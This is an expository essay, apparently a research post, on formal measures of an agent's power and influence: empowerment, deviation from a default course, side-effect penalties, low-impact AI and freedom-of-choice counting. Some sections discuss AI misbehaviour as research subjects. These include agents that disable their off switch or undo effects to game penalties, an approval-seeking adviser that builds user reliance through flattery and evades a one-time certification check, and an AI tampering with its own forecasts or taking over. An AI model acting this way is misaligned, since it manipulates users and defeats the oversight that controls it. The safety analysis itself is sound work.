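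Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows the present state. Suppose the agent's only control is a button that switches a lamp on if it's off and off if it's on. If the agent knows whether the lamp is on, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its empowerment is 0, because the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. Similarly, Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid, which has 2 bits if it knows its position and none if it doesn't. Klyubin and colleagues show that extra knowledge of the starting state can raise empowerment but never lowers it, since an agent can always ignore what it knows.

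### Actions that respond to what happens

The original definition assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, but real agents observe what is happening and adapt. If the agent with the button can look at the lamp before deciding whether to press, it can have the lamp on or off as it likes, even though a plan made without looking would have given it no control.

Once actions respond to observations, however, information flows in both directions. A chameleon who listens to the debate and then votes with the majority shares a lot of information with the Senate, all of which has flowed from the Senate to him. Directed information separates the two flows. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the definition

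I(X₁…Xₙ → Y₁…Yₙ) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations revealed. If the chameleon's earlier observations include how the Senate is leaning, his vote adds no information beyond them, and the sum is 0. Total mutual information is the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues credit Philippe Capdepuy with redefining empowerment in 2011 as the maximum directed information from actions to observations over all the policies available to an agent, including those that respond to its observations.

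"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" extends the definition of empowerment to any two periods of time, so one could measure, for example, how much an agent's actions this week can affect what happens next year. It defines an agent's plasticity as the information that can flow the other way, from what the agent observes to what it does. The paper proves that empowerment and plasticity can be in tension, because the total information exchanged is the sum of the two flows.

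Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, call directed information very difficult to optimise directly in Markov decision processes, and researchers often maximise a simpler sum of the information gained at each step. Lucas and Precup also show why the maximum over policies matters. In a world with two states and two actions, they searched for a policy with high plasticity and found one with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of what they call empowerment. They calculated both figures for that policy alone, and an agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way adds no information of its own, however much it could do if it behaved differently.

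Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that allowing for feedback would make little difference in most situations and would require much more computation. Feedback may make little difference in mazes, where the agent knows where it is and its moves have predictable results. It seems more likely to matter in an unfamiliar environment, where the agent has to learn the state of its surroundings before it can influence them much.

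### What the bits leave out

The best argument for empowerment is that it requires only a channel, with no need to specify what the agent wants or what the results are worth. The same definition therefore applies to a lamp switch, a robot arm and a bacterium. Empowerment also assigns intermediate values to partial influence, which neither the count of reachable worlds nor the share of controllable events can do. Klyubin and colleagues hoped that it would capture the way money gives a person more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and sugar does for a bacterium.

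Some evidence suggests that a measure defined without goals can still pick out the situations that matter for a goal. Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment over three steps for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Empowerment was generally higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, even though the calculation did not include the goal of delivering passengers. This is less surprising given that the taxi's list of actions already implied the goal. The designers had included actions for picking up and dropping off passengers, which have an effect only in the right places.

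Empowerment counts the distinguishable results an agent can produce, regardless of their importance. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that it sees. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. Empowerment also ignores how much harm an agent can do. Someone who can only open or close the gates of a dam above a town has at most 1 bit, while A has 3 bits with its three lamps. One could measure only the variables that matter, such as how many people survive, but someone would have to choose those variables, and even a choice between everyone surviving and nobody surviving would count as only 1 bit.

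A capacity also describes what a sender can achieve by using a channel many times. In Shannon's theory, the sender can spread each message over a long series of signals, so that errors in some of them can be corrected from the rest. With its faulty wiring, A has a capacity of 1.6 bits, which corresponds to about three distinguishable results, and over many rounds it could send messages at that rate with almost no errors. In a single round, however, it cannot reliably produce even one pattern, because the chance that all three lamps come out as intended is only 73%. Someone sending messages can usually repeat signals, but an agent that has one chance to open the dam depends on how likely that one attempt is to work.

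## How far can an agent move the world from its default course?

Measures of deviation quantify how far an agent could move the world from its default course, which is what would happen if the agent were absent or did nothing. For example, a dam operator could open the gates and flood a town that would otherwise stay dry.

### Total variation distance

The simplest of these measures uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

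TV(P, Q) = max_E |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no world is possible under both. An agent's power can be measured as the largest distance that any of its policies can produce between P, the distribution under that policy, and Q, the distribution on the default course. This equals the size of Dahl's M for the event whose probability the agent can change most.

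By default, the lamp room is certain to stay dark. A can light lamp 1, which lowers the probability of a dark room from 1 to 0, so A scores 1, as does B. If C tosses its coins, the room stays dark once in 1,024 times, so C scores 0.999. D scores 0. Unreliable actions get intermediate scores, so if the dam's gates jam one time in five, the operator scores 0.8. This makes the distance a better guide than channel capacity when an agent has only one attempt.

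The score depends heavily on what would have happened anyway. Suppose that when nobody intervenes, a separate coin toss decides whether each lamp comes on. A can then make sure all three of its lamps are on, which would otherwise happen one time in eight, so A scores 0.875. B scores 0.999. C scores 0, because it only replaces one set of coin tosses with another.

Total variation distance shows that an agent has changed the world but does not measure the size of the change. An agent that lights just one of ten lamps can score 1, the maximum, so an agent that sets all ten can't score higher. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses this distance to measure the power of an AI adviser, but concedes that it cannot distinguish a small displacement from a catastrophic one.

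A weighted distance would need to specify how far apart any two worlds are. If we count the lamps that differ, the distance from the default is the smallest average number of lamps that someone would have to switch to turn one distribution into the other. A then scores 3, B 10, C 5 and D 0. But this again treats all lamps as equal. For the dam, someone would have to decide how much further a flooded town is from the default than a flooded field, and the probabilities can't be used to decide that. We can at least postpone the decision. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026), a paper on how learning systems can represent the effects of actions, keeps the whole list of differences from a reference future. It gives positive numbers to events that an action makes more likely and negative numbers to events that the action makes less likely, so people with different values can apply their own weights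 to the same list.

### Which default?

Most of the work on choosing a default comes from research on side effects, which tries to train agents to complete a task without needlessly disturbing everything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward − β · d(s; s′).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline and d are separate choices, and each can cause different problems.

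The starting state works as a baseline only if nothing would change without the agent. If a caretaker lights lamp 10 every evening, comparing the result with the dark room at the start gives D a total variation score of 1, although D has done nothing. In training, the same mistake gives an agent a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the sushi isn't in its way. But once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt.

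A second option is to compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein instead imagine that nobody ever deployed the agent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that this is slightly different, because an agent's mere presence can have effects. Neither baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with the diner's meal, but both create a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent gets a reward for doing so. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt to break.

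The third option compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is then penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing it.

For d, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

S is the set of all states, and R(s; y) is how easily the agent can reach state y from s. Without a time discount, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. A discount also lowers R when y takes longer to reach. The formula takes the reachability the agent has lost for each state and averages it over all states. For example, A can normally reach 8 of the 1,024 patterns of light. If it permanently breaks lamp 1, it can reach only 4, so the undiscounted measure is 4/1,024. The total variation distance between the final patterns would be 0, because a broken lamp is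 as dark as one that is switched off.

A simpler measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change gives it its maximum value, so, like total variation distance, it ignores the size of the change. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that the agent has to push out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On the longer route, the agent can still move the box afterwards, although it can't restore the exact starting position. The simpler measure penalised both routes equally, and the agent took the short one whichever baseline was used. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

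The table gives the results for relative reachability with a time discount.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Takes the safe route |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back | Takes the safe route |
| Inaction at the last step | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Takes the safe route |

Without the discount, offsetting disappeared because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. The researchers ran these tests in tiny grid worlds that they had built or chosen to expose particular faults, and they picked the most favourable β for each penalty in each world. The tests show that the faults are real, but not how the penalties would work elsewhere.

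Relative reachability is also a poor measure of power by itself. It counts only losses, so A would still score 0 if it gained control of the other seven lamps. In another test, with inaction from the start as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for gains as well did not. The measure also covers only what the agent itself can reach, so breaking lamp 10, which A could never light, would not affect A's score.

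### Delayed and accumulated effects

In 2018 the last-step baseline looked best, but it has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so the breakage becomes part of the baseline before it happens. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by also predicting how each state would develop if the agent did nothing further. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues found in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that this was not enough. They describe an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default, so it has no reason to go back and close the door.

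In an Alignment Forum post that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna gives a more alarming example. If the agent accelerates a car and then does nothing, the car rolls through a red light and hits a pedestrian. With the last-step baseline, the agent has already been penalised for the collision and would be penalised again for braking. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the car would never have left, so the collision counts as the agent's effect and braking removes that effect. Braking is a form of offsetting, so people sometimes want the agent to offset its effects.

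The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the default from the start. It also defines a penalty as encouraging interference if, when the agent has no task, some policy does better than the default one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the last-step baseline, on the grounds that it penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing.

Inaction from the start seems clearly better as a baseline for measuring power, as opposed to training an agent. Offsetting arises only if something rewards the agent for a low score, but accumulation still matters. If A lights one lamp a minute, the last-step baseline shows a change of one lamp each time and never shows all three. A company or an AI system that gained power gradually would look similarly harmless at every step.

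Any inaction baseline still depends on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) consider an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds nothing to the side-effect penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same default would make any competent driver look very powerful for staying on the road. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to choose it for that situation, and the choice may be open to abuse. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks of an AI agent's actions, fixes the default action in a contract. An operator who could choose the default after seeing the price would pick whichever one made the agent's effects look smallest.

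### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman applies the idea of deviation to an AI system that can act only by advising a person. Such a system can change the person's habits without changing their goals, even though it seems safe because the person can always ignore it. For example, someone who asks for driving directions may find that they are usually right and stop checking them, and a year later may be unable to work out the route alone.

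The model follows the person and the adviser through a series of rounds. The fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice in round t is εₜ. With probability 1 − εₜ the person does what they would have done anyway, and with probability εₜ they do what the adviser's message directs:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ).

Here xₜ is the state of the world, mₜ is the message, T₀ gives the probabilities of the next state if the person acts by default, and D gives them if the person obeys. The second equation describes how reliance changes:

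εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

A fraction δ of existing reliance fades each round, and each message adds to it. The term η(mₜ) is larger for flattering or engaging messages, and the factor 1 − εₜ makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1. If nothing fades and every message has η = 0.1, reliance goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.19 and approaches 1. If 5% fades each round, reliance levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds.

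Oberman defines power differently for the adviser and the person being advised. The adviser's power is the largest total variation distance it can create between the person's course and their default course without the adviser. The comparison covers the discounted share of time that the person spends in each combination of state and action. In a single round, let J₀ be the default distribution over actions and results, and J_m the distribution when the person obeys message m. If the person obeys with probability ε, the actual distribution is (1 − ε)J₀ + εJ_m. This differs from the default by ε(J_m − J₀), so the distance is ε times what it would be if the person always obeyed. For example, if A normally leaves its three lamps dark but follows an adviser 20% of the time, the adviser scores 0.2 in one round. If A always obeyed, the adviser would score 1, the same as A itself.

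The person's power is the value that they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u(x, ε; π, σ).

The person chooses a plan π, the adviser chooses the messages σ that are worst for that plan, and V_u is the total value, measured by the person's own standard u and discounted over time. Reliance stays fixed at ε for this calculation. Oberman's full definition includes the guaranteed value for every possible u, so it needs no assumption about how likely different goals are.

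In the paper's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always do the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. A kind adviser might always recommend the hard task, and the person would then get the full 1, but the guarantee would still be 1 − ε because the adviser could change its advice at any time. Guaranteed value therefore reflects the kind of unexercised power over people that worries Bales.

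### Why reliance shifts power

More reliance never reduces the adviser's power, because a more trusted adviser can imitate a less trusted one. Suppose ε, the chance that the person acts on the adviser's message, rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The adviser can send its old message 40% of the time and otherwise tell the person to do whatever they were going to do. The person then acts on the old message 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, as before. The adviser can therefore still bring about everything it could at 0.2, and more. The person's guarantee is the worst case over what the adviser might do, so this larger set of possibilities can lower the guarantee but never raise it.

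This argument relies on an assumption Oberman calls Echo: for anything the person could do, some message or random mixture of messages recommends it and leads to the same results. Without Echo, more reliance can hurt the adviser. An adviser that can only recommend the easy task, but wants the person to do the hard one, would rather have the person ignore it. Echo seems reasonable for a language model that can write almost anything.

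Even a small amount of reliance can greatly reduce what a person is guaranteed to achieve, because a diversion in one round can affect all the rounds that follow. If each round has a value between 0 and 1 and is weighted by γ relative to the round before, an ε chance of diversion in each round lowers the person's guarantee by at most ε/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the guarantee could fall by up to 5, which is half of the maximum possible total of 10.

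### When building reliance pays

Oberman asks whether an adviser that maximises the person's approval would build up reliance on purpose. The adviser can send either an ordinary answer, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or a reliance-building message, which is slightly less useful and so lowers immediate approval by c. Approval also includes a bonus αε, assuming that people who already defer to the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher.

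Starting from no reliance, one reliance-building message adds αη to approval in the next round, and a little less in each later round as reliance fades. With later rounds discounted, the total gain is αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). This exceeds the cost c when γ is greater than

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

An adviser less patient than this never builds reliance. A more patient one does, but each message gains less than the last because there is less reliance left to gain. If nothing fades, it builds reliance for some number of rounds and then answers helpfully from then on, once ε has reached

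ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold γ* is 0.5. At γ = 0.55, the adviser builds reliance for two rounds and stops at ε = 0.19. At γ = 0.9, it keeps building reliance until ε is at least 0.89, and at γ = 0.99, until ε is about 0.99.

Oberman's example comparing 15-round and 16-round sessions uses slower growth in reliance, with α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. The relationship resets after each session. If the adviser sends a reliance-building message in the first round of a 15-round session, it loses 0.1 in approval and gains about 0.097 over the other 14 rounds, so sending one is never worthwhile. With a sixteenth round, the gain rises to about 0.102, which exceeds the loss.

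The adviser's behaviour changes suddenly at 16 rounds, but the effect is tiny. Only the first message is worth using to build reliance, and it raises ε to just 0.01. If the sessions never ended, the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds in a row and stop with ε at about 0.47. The threshold matters mainly because it shows that the same system with the same rewards can behave differently depending on how long a relationship lasts, which short tests could miss.

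The approval bonus is Oberman's assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that users rated conversations higher when they had more potential for disempowerment. In some of these, Claude wrote personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The ratings fit the assumption, but they come from different conversations, so they don't show that a more reliant person would rate the same answer more highly.

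There is also some evidence about reliance itself. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants, in which 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice. That is not an estimate of ε, since many of them may have already agreed with the advice. Trust also doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar decisions about donating money whether they had talked to an AI system, a person or nobody.

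### Why one check at launch fails

Suppose a regulator certifies at launch that ε is 0, and requires that no message ever shift the person's next step by more than the current ε. Every message would pass because the shift in one round is ε times a distance that cannot exceed 1. The limit rises along with the reliance it is supposed to restrain. In the example with endless sessions, an adviser certified at 0 would reach 0.47 without breaking the rule, and a more patient one would get closer to 1. Oberman proves that a bound based on the certified level cannot rule out a nearly total loss of guaranteed value unless it also takes into account how far ahead the adviser plans.

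A stricter limit on each message would not solve the problem either, because a flattering message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, so it changes nothing in that round. This result applies to checks on single messages and certificates issued once. Oberman does not cover adaptive methods, such as measuring reliance repeatedly and intervening when it rises.

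Oberman considers two safeguards that have some effect. The first is a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. It limits how much guaranteed value the person can lose from their current position, but it doesn't undo changes already made to the world. If an adviser with ε capped at 0.05 keeps steering towards an inescapable bad state, the chance of avoiding it for 50 rounds is only about 8%. The second safeguard is to reset the relationship regularly, as in the 15-round sessions. Short enough sessions remove the incentive to build reliance, but they don't limit how much an adviser could build if it had some other motive. With η = 0.1, an adviser that tried could reach 0.77 within 15 rounds. A cap also limits good advice, and a reset also erases useful memory.

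### Compliance, wants and skill

The model describes compliance with one number, ε. But a person might follow an assistant's directions every day and ignore its views on money, so the same ε could stand for very different amounts of power. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plan. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Finally, the model assumes that reliance doesn't depend on how good the advice is, which suits a worst-case analysis but would be a strange assumption in a forecast.

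The model treats the person's goals and unassisted ability as fixed. An adviser that changed someone's goals could lead them to choose freely what they would once have rejected, and Oberman leaves that possibility to later work. If the driver loses the ability to find the way alone, the model doesn't count that loss, because it always compares the present with what the driver could do at the start. Neither a cap on reliance nor a reset would restore that skill.

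## What counts as an effect, and where does the environment end?

Measuring an agent's distance from a default course requires deciding which differences count. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a way to let a powerful AI system work without changing the world in important ways. Their basic difficulty is that everything an agent does or fails to do changes where particles end up, and these differences compound over time. If every difference counts, a moth and a government both affect nearly everything that comes after them.

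### Moths and the weather

The objection is clearest in the case of weather. Edward Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In the simulations he described, small errors in the broad weather pattern doubled about every three days. Errors in the positions of individual clouds doubled within hours, and seemed to spread to the broad pattern after a day or so. If the real atmosphere behaves this way, a disturbance the size of a wingbeat could grow until it changed the whole pattern. Lorenz called the evidence for this instability overwhelming, but he left the butterfly question open because he didn't know whether such a small disturbance could spread through calm air or cross the equator.

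The same growth of errors limits prediction, and Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can predict storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes leaves errors only in smaller motions. If those errors grow twice as fast, the better model gains 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds

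7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

Some recent work puts the limit further out. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used the AI weather model GraphCast to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they adjusted the starting conditions step by step to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of longer forecasts some skill lasted 33 days. The method requires knowing the later weather, so it shows that better starting conditions exist but doesn't show that a forecaster could find them in time.

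GraphCast may also understate how fast small errors grow, since the version they used doesn't represent anything as small as a cloud. Palmer describes a test in which researchers made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in an AI model called Pangu. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) mentions the same failure in Aurora, another AI model. Whether the limit is two weeks or five makes little difference to a measure of influence, though, because over a long enough horizon the measure would still count the moth as influencing everything.

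Lorenz also pointed out that if one flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and the same is true of every other flap and everything people do. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of events. This helps to answer the objection by distinguishing a flap from a government's energy policy, which can change how often heatwaves occur.

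We can make this difference exact with a chaotic lamp. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that doubles every minute and drops its whole-number part whenever it reaches 1, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. After 20 minutes, the lamp comes on if x is at least one half. A moth can add 1/2²¹, about half a millionth, to x at the start. Twenty doublings turn this addition into exactly one half, so the moth always reverses whether the lamp comes on.

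But if x is equally likely to start anywhere, the lamp has an even chance of coming on whether or not the moth flaps, so Dahl's M, the total variation distance and the channel capacity are all 0. The moth is like the agent whose button reverses a lamp it can't see, but an agent that knew x precisely enough would have complete control of the lamp. The chaos objection therefore defeats measures that compare what happens with what would have happened, but it is much weaker against measures that compare probabilities.

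### Noise and foresight

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't count this as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They care about which changes someone could have predicted beforehand.

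One version of this idea ignores effects that can't be distinguished from the world's ordinary noise. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. If nobody today can tell whether this person existed, their impact was probably very low. They formalize this with an ideal observer who examines a random sample of facts about the world, perhaps 50 years after the AI system did or didn't start. The score is the smallest fraction of the facts the observer would need to see for the evidence to be more than ten times as likely under one possibility as under the other. A small fraction indicates a large impact, since an AI system that had reshaped the world would leave traces everywhere.

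Suppose that coin tosses decide the ten lamps by default, and that A and B would each turn on all the lamps they can. Each lamp that B controls is twice as likely to be lit with B as without it. Seeing four of them lit is 16 times as likely with B, which exceeds the threshold of ten, so B's score is 40%. A's three lamps give a ratio of at most 8, so an observer who examined the whole room would still not detect A by this standard, even though A completely controls those lamps. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

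Noise can also hide important effects. Someone who secretly started a cholera outbreak in Victorian London might be undetectable today, because outbreaks also happened without any such person. An agent that raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 1.5% would be very hard to detect from a few years of events. A measure that discards everything below some threshold would discard small changes in the probability of a disaster along with effects like the moth's, which really are lost in the noise.

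The other version counts only effects that the agent can foresee. This resolves the problems with the moth and the breakfast, and it assigns more influence to agents that forecast better, which seems right for the chaotic lamp. But it treats ignorance as weakness. Factory managers who don't know that their waste is poisonous would have no influence over the health of the town, even though people's health depends on what the managers do. Requiring foresight makes this closer to a measure of control than of influence.

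It also matters who makes the forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the AI system's own probabilities, and they worry about what would happen if the system modified the part of itself that calculates them. For measuring power, the best forecast available to an outside observer seems a better choice. The moth then scores almost nothing, and the factory gets the right score once someone understands the poison. The main weakness is that the measure would understate the influence of an agent that could forecast much better than any observer.

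### Describing the world by chosen variables

Even comparing the probabilities of possible worlds with and without the AI system running is useless if each world is described completely. A complete description includes whether the system is running, so no world is possible in both cases, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is always 1, whatever the system does.

Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is coarse-graining. They choose a long list of variables and treat two worlds as the same if every variable on the list has the same value in both. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent system would take millions or billions of variables. Nobody would have to measure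 them all, because the list only determines which worlds count as different.

They then define impact as

R = max_v |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|,

where v runs over all possible combinations of values. "On" means that the AI system starts, and "off" means that a random fault in a wire prevents it from starting. The system's designers subtract a multiple of R from its reward. They have to leave out variables that depend directly on the switch, such as the system's own electricity use. The electricity use of the whole county can stay on the list if the system's share would be lost in the noise.

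Armstrong and Levinstein use such a diverse set of variables because they want it to be impossible for an AI system to gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that a system that had already taken over the world could set every variable to any value. The penalty would therefore have to deter the system before it took over.

R has a more basic flaw as a measure of power. It compares the probabilities of single combinations, and when many variables are unpredictable, every combination is improbable. If coin tosses decide the ten lamps by default and B turns them all on, R is 0.999. Suppose we add ten lamps in another room, which coin tosses decide whatever B does. B acts as it did before, but R falls to about 0.001 because no pattern of the twenty lamps has a probability above 1/1,024.

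Armstrong and Levinstein allow other ways of comparing the probabilities, and total variation distance would stay at 0.999 in this example. But with a long enough list of variables, even a moth could score highly on this measure. If a moth raised the probability of each of a million independent yes-or-no variables from 50% to 50.1%, the total variation distance would be about 0.68. With a billion variables, it would be almost exactly 1. The average change per variable would be 0.1 percentage points in both cases, so the average is more stable, although it ignores which combinations an agent can produce.

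### One lamp with 1,000 shades

The choice of variables also determines the grain, which is how finely the description divides the world. Suppose one of the ten lamps turns out to have a dimmer with 1,000 settings, including off, and we had been describing the other 999 settings as "on". Counting each setting separately, the room now has 1,000 × 2⁹ = 512,000 possible worlds, or 18.97 bits. The effect on A's scores depends on whether the dimmer belongs to one of A's lamps.

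| A's share of | Every lamp on or off | Dimmer on lamp 1, which A controls | Dimmer on lamp 10, which A cannot affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Possible worlds | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.0016% |
| Bits | 30% | 63% | 16% |

If A controls the dimmer, it can reach 4,000 worlds instead of 8. Its share of worlds stays the same, because the number of possible worlds has also grown by a factor of 500. But its share of bits rises from 3 of 10 to 11.97 of 18.97, because the finely adjustable lamp carries more information than the other nine together. If the dimmer is on lamp 10 instead, A can do exactly what it could before, but its share of worlds falls by a factor of 500 and its share of bits roughly halves.

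The share of lamps looks safe only because we count the dimmer as one variable. We could instead describe that lamp with 999 yes-or-no variables, one per setting above off, for whether the lamp is at least that bright. If A controls the lamp, A then affects 1,001 of the 1,008 variables in the room, or 99%.

Complete control also gets harder to achieve as we distinguish outcomes more finely, and Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish them finely enough. Even an agent that sets all ten lamps can bring about almost none of the possible worlds if their description includes the exact temperature of each bulb.

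### Red buses and blue buses

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ask when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. They assume three principles:

- Any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two different options give more freedom than one of them alone.
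- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

They prove that the only ranking that satisfies all three principles is the one that counts the options. Sets of two options show why. By the first principle, {a} and {c} tie, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {c, b}. {b} and {d} also tie, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {d, c}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, whatever the four options are. The argument extends to larger sets, and the second principle guarantees that a set with more options ranks higher.

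Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of counting naive, and a standard example with buses shows its flaw. A commuter who can only take a red bus has no more choice than one who can only take the train. If both can now also take a blue bus, they still have equal freedom by the third principle, but a choice between a bus and a train seems to offer more than a choice between two buses that differ only in colour. A's dimmer is an extreme case of this, since its 1,000 settings differ only in brightness.

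The third principle is therefore the one to give up, because how much an option adds depends on which options are already available. We could treat the two buses as a single option, but then we would need a rule for when options are similar enough to merge, which is the problem of grain again. We could instead measure how far apart the options are, which favours having a bus and a train over having two buses. But range and number can conflict, and we would have to decide how many similar buses are worth as much as one train. We could also count only the options that a person might have good reason to choose, but the measure would then depend on goals.

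### Counting in units of space and time

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends a way of counting options that does not depend on how people name them. In *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, Carter (1992) considers whether freedom can be measured if it means only that other people don't stop you from acting. Critics had argued that it can't be, or that measuring it gives absurd results. In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) argues that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things it lets a person do, so weighting each option by its worth would measure the wrong thing. Instead, he divides actions into equal units of space and time, and considers which actions a person could physically perform together.

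Units of space work fairly well for the buses. Two buses on the same road move through the same places, so their difference in colour adds nothing to the count, while the train goes somewhere else. The dimmer is harder because its shades all come from one place and differ in brightness. A count that ignored brightness would treat every shade as the same, so telling them apart would require deciding how finely to divide brightness.

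One objection to Carter is that space can be divided ever more finely, so the number of units is arbitrary. That need not matter for a share, provided everyone uses the same grid. Suppose an agent can fill or empty each cell in 30% of a warehouse and can't affect the rest. However fine the grid, it affects 30% of the cells and has 30% of the bits. But the share of possible worlds it can reach shrinks as the grid gets finer. With ten cells, it can reach 0.78% of them, as A does in the lamp room. With 100 cells, it can reach fewer than one in 10²⁰. A fixed physical unit therefore answers the objection for the share of variables and the share of bits, but not for the share of worlds.

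Another reply is that the physical size of an effect is a poor guide to its importance. Signing a declaration of war moves a pen a few centimetres, while a bulldozer moves tonnes of earth. This example counts more against a measure of freedom than against a measure of influence, because influence includes the war that follows. But measuring influence by volume also gives absurd results. A radio mast would have more influence than a murderer, because its signal spreads through space at the speed of light while the murderer might affect only one room. Carter can answer that the amount of freedom someone has is a separate question from its value. We could say the same about influence, but then we couldn't tell whom to worry about from the amount of influence alone.

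### The time horizon

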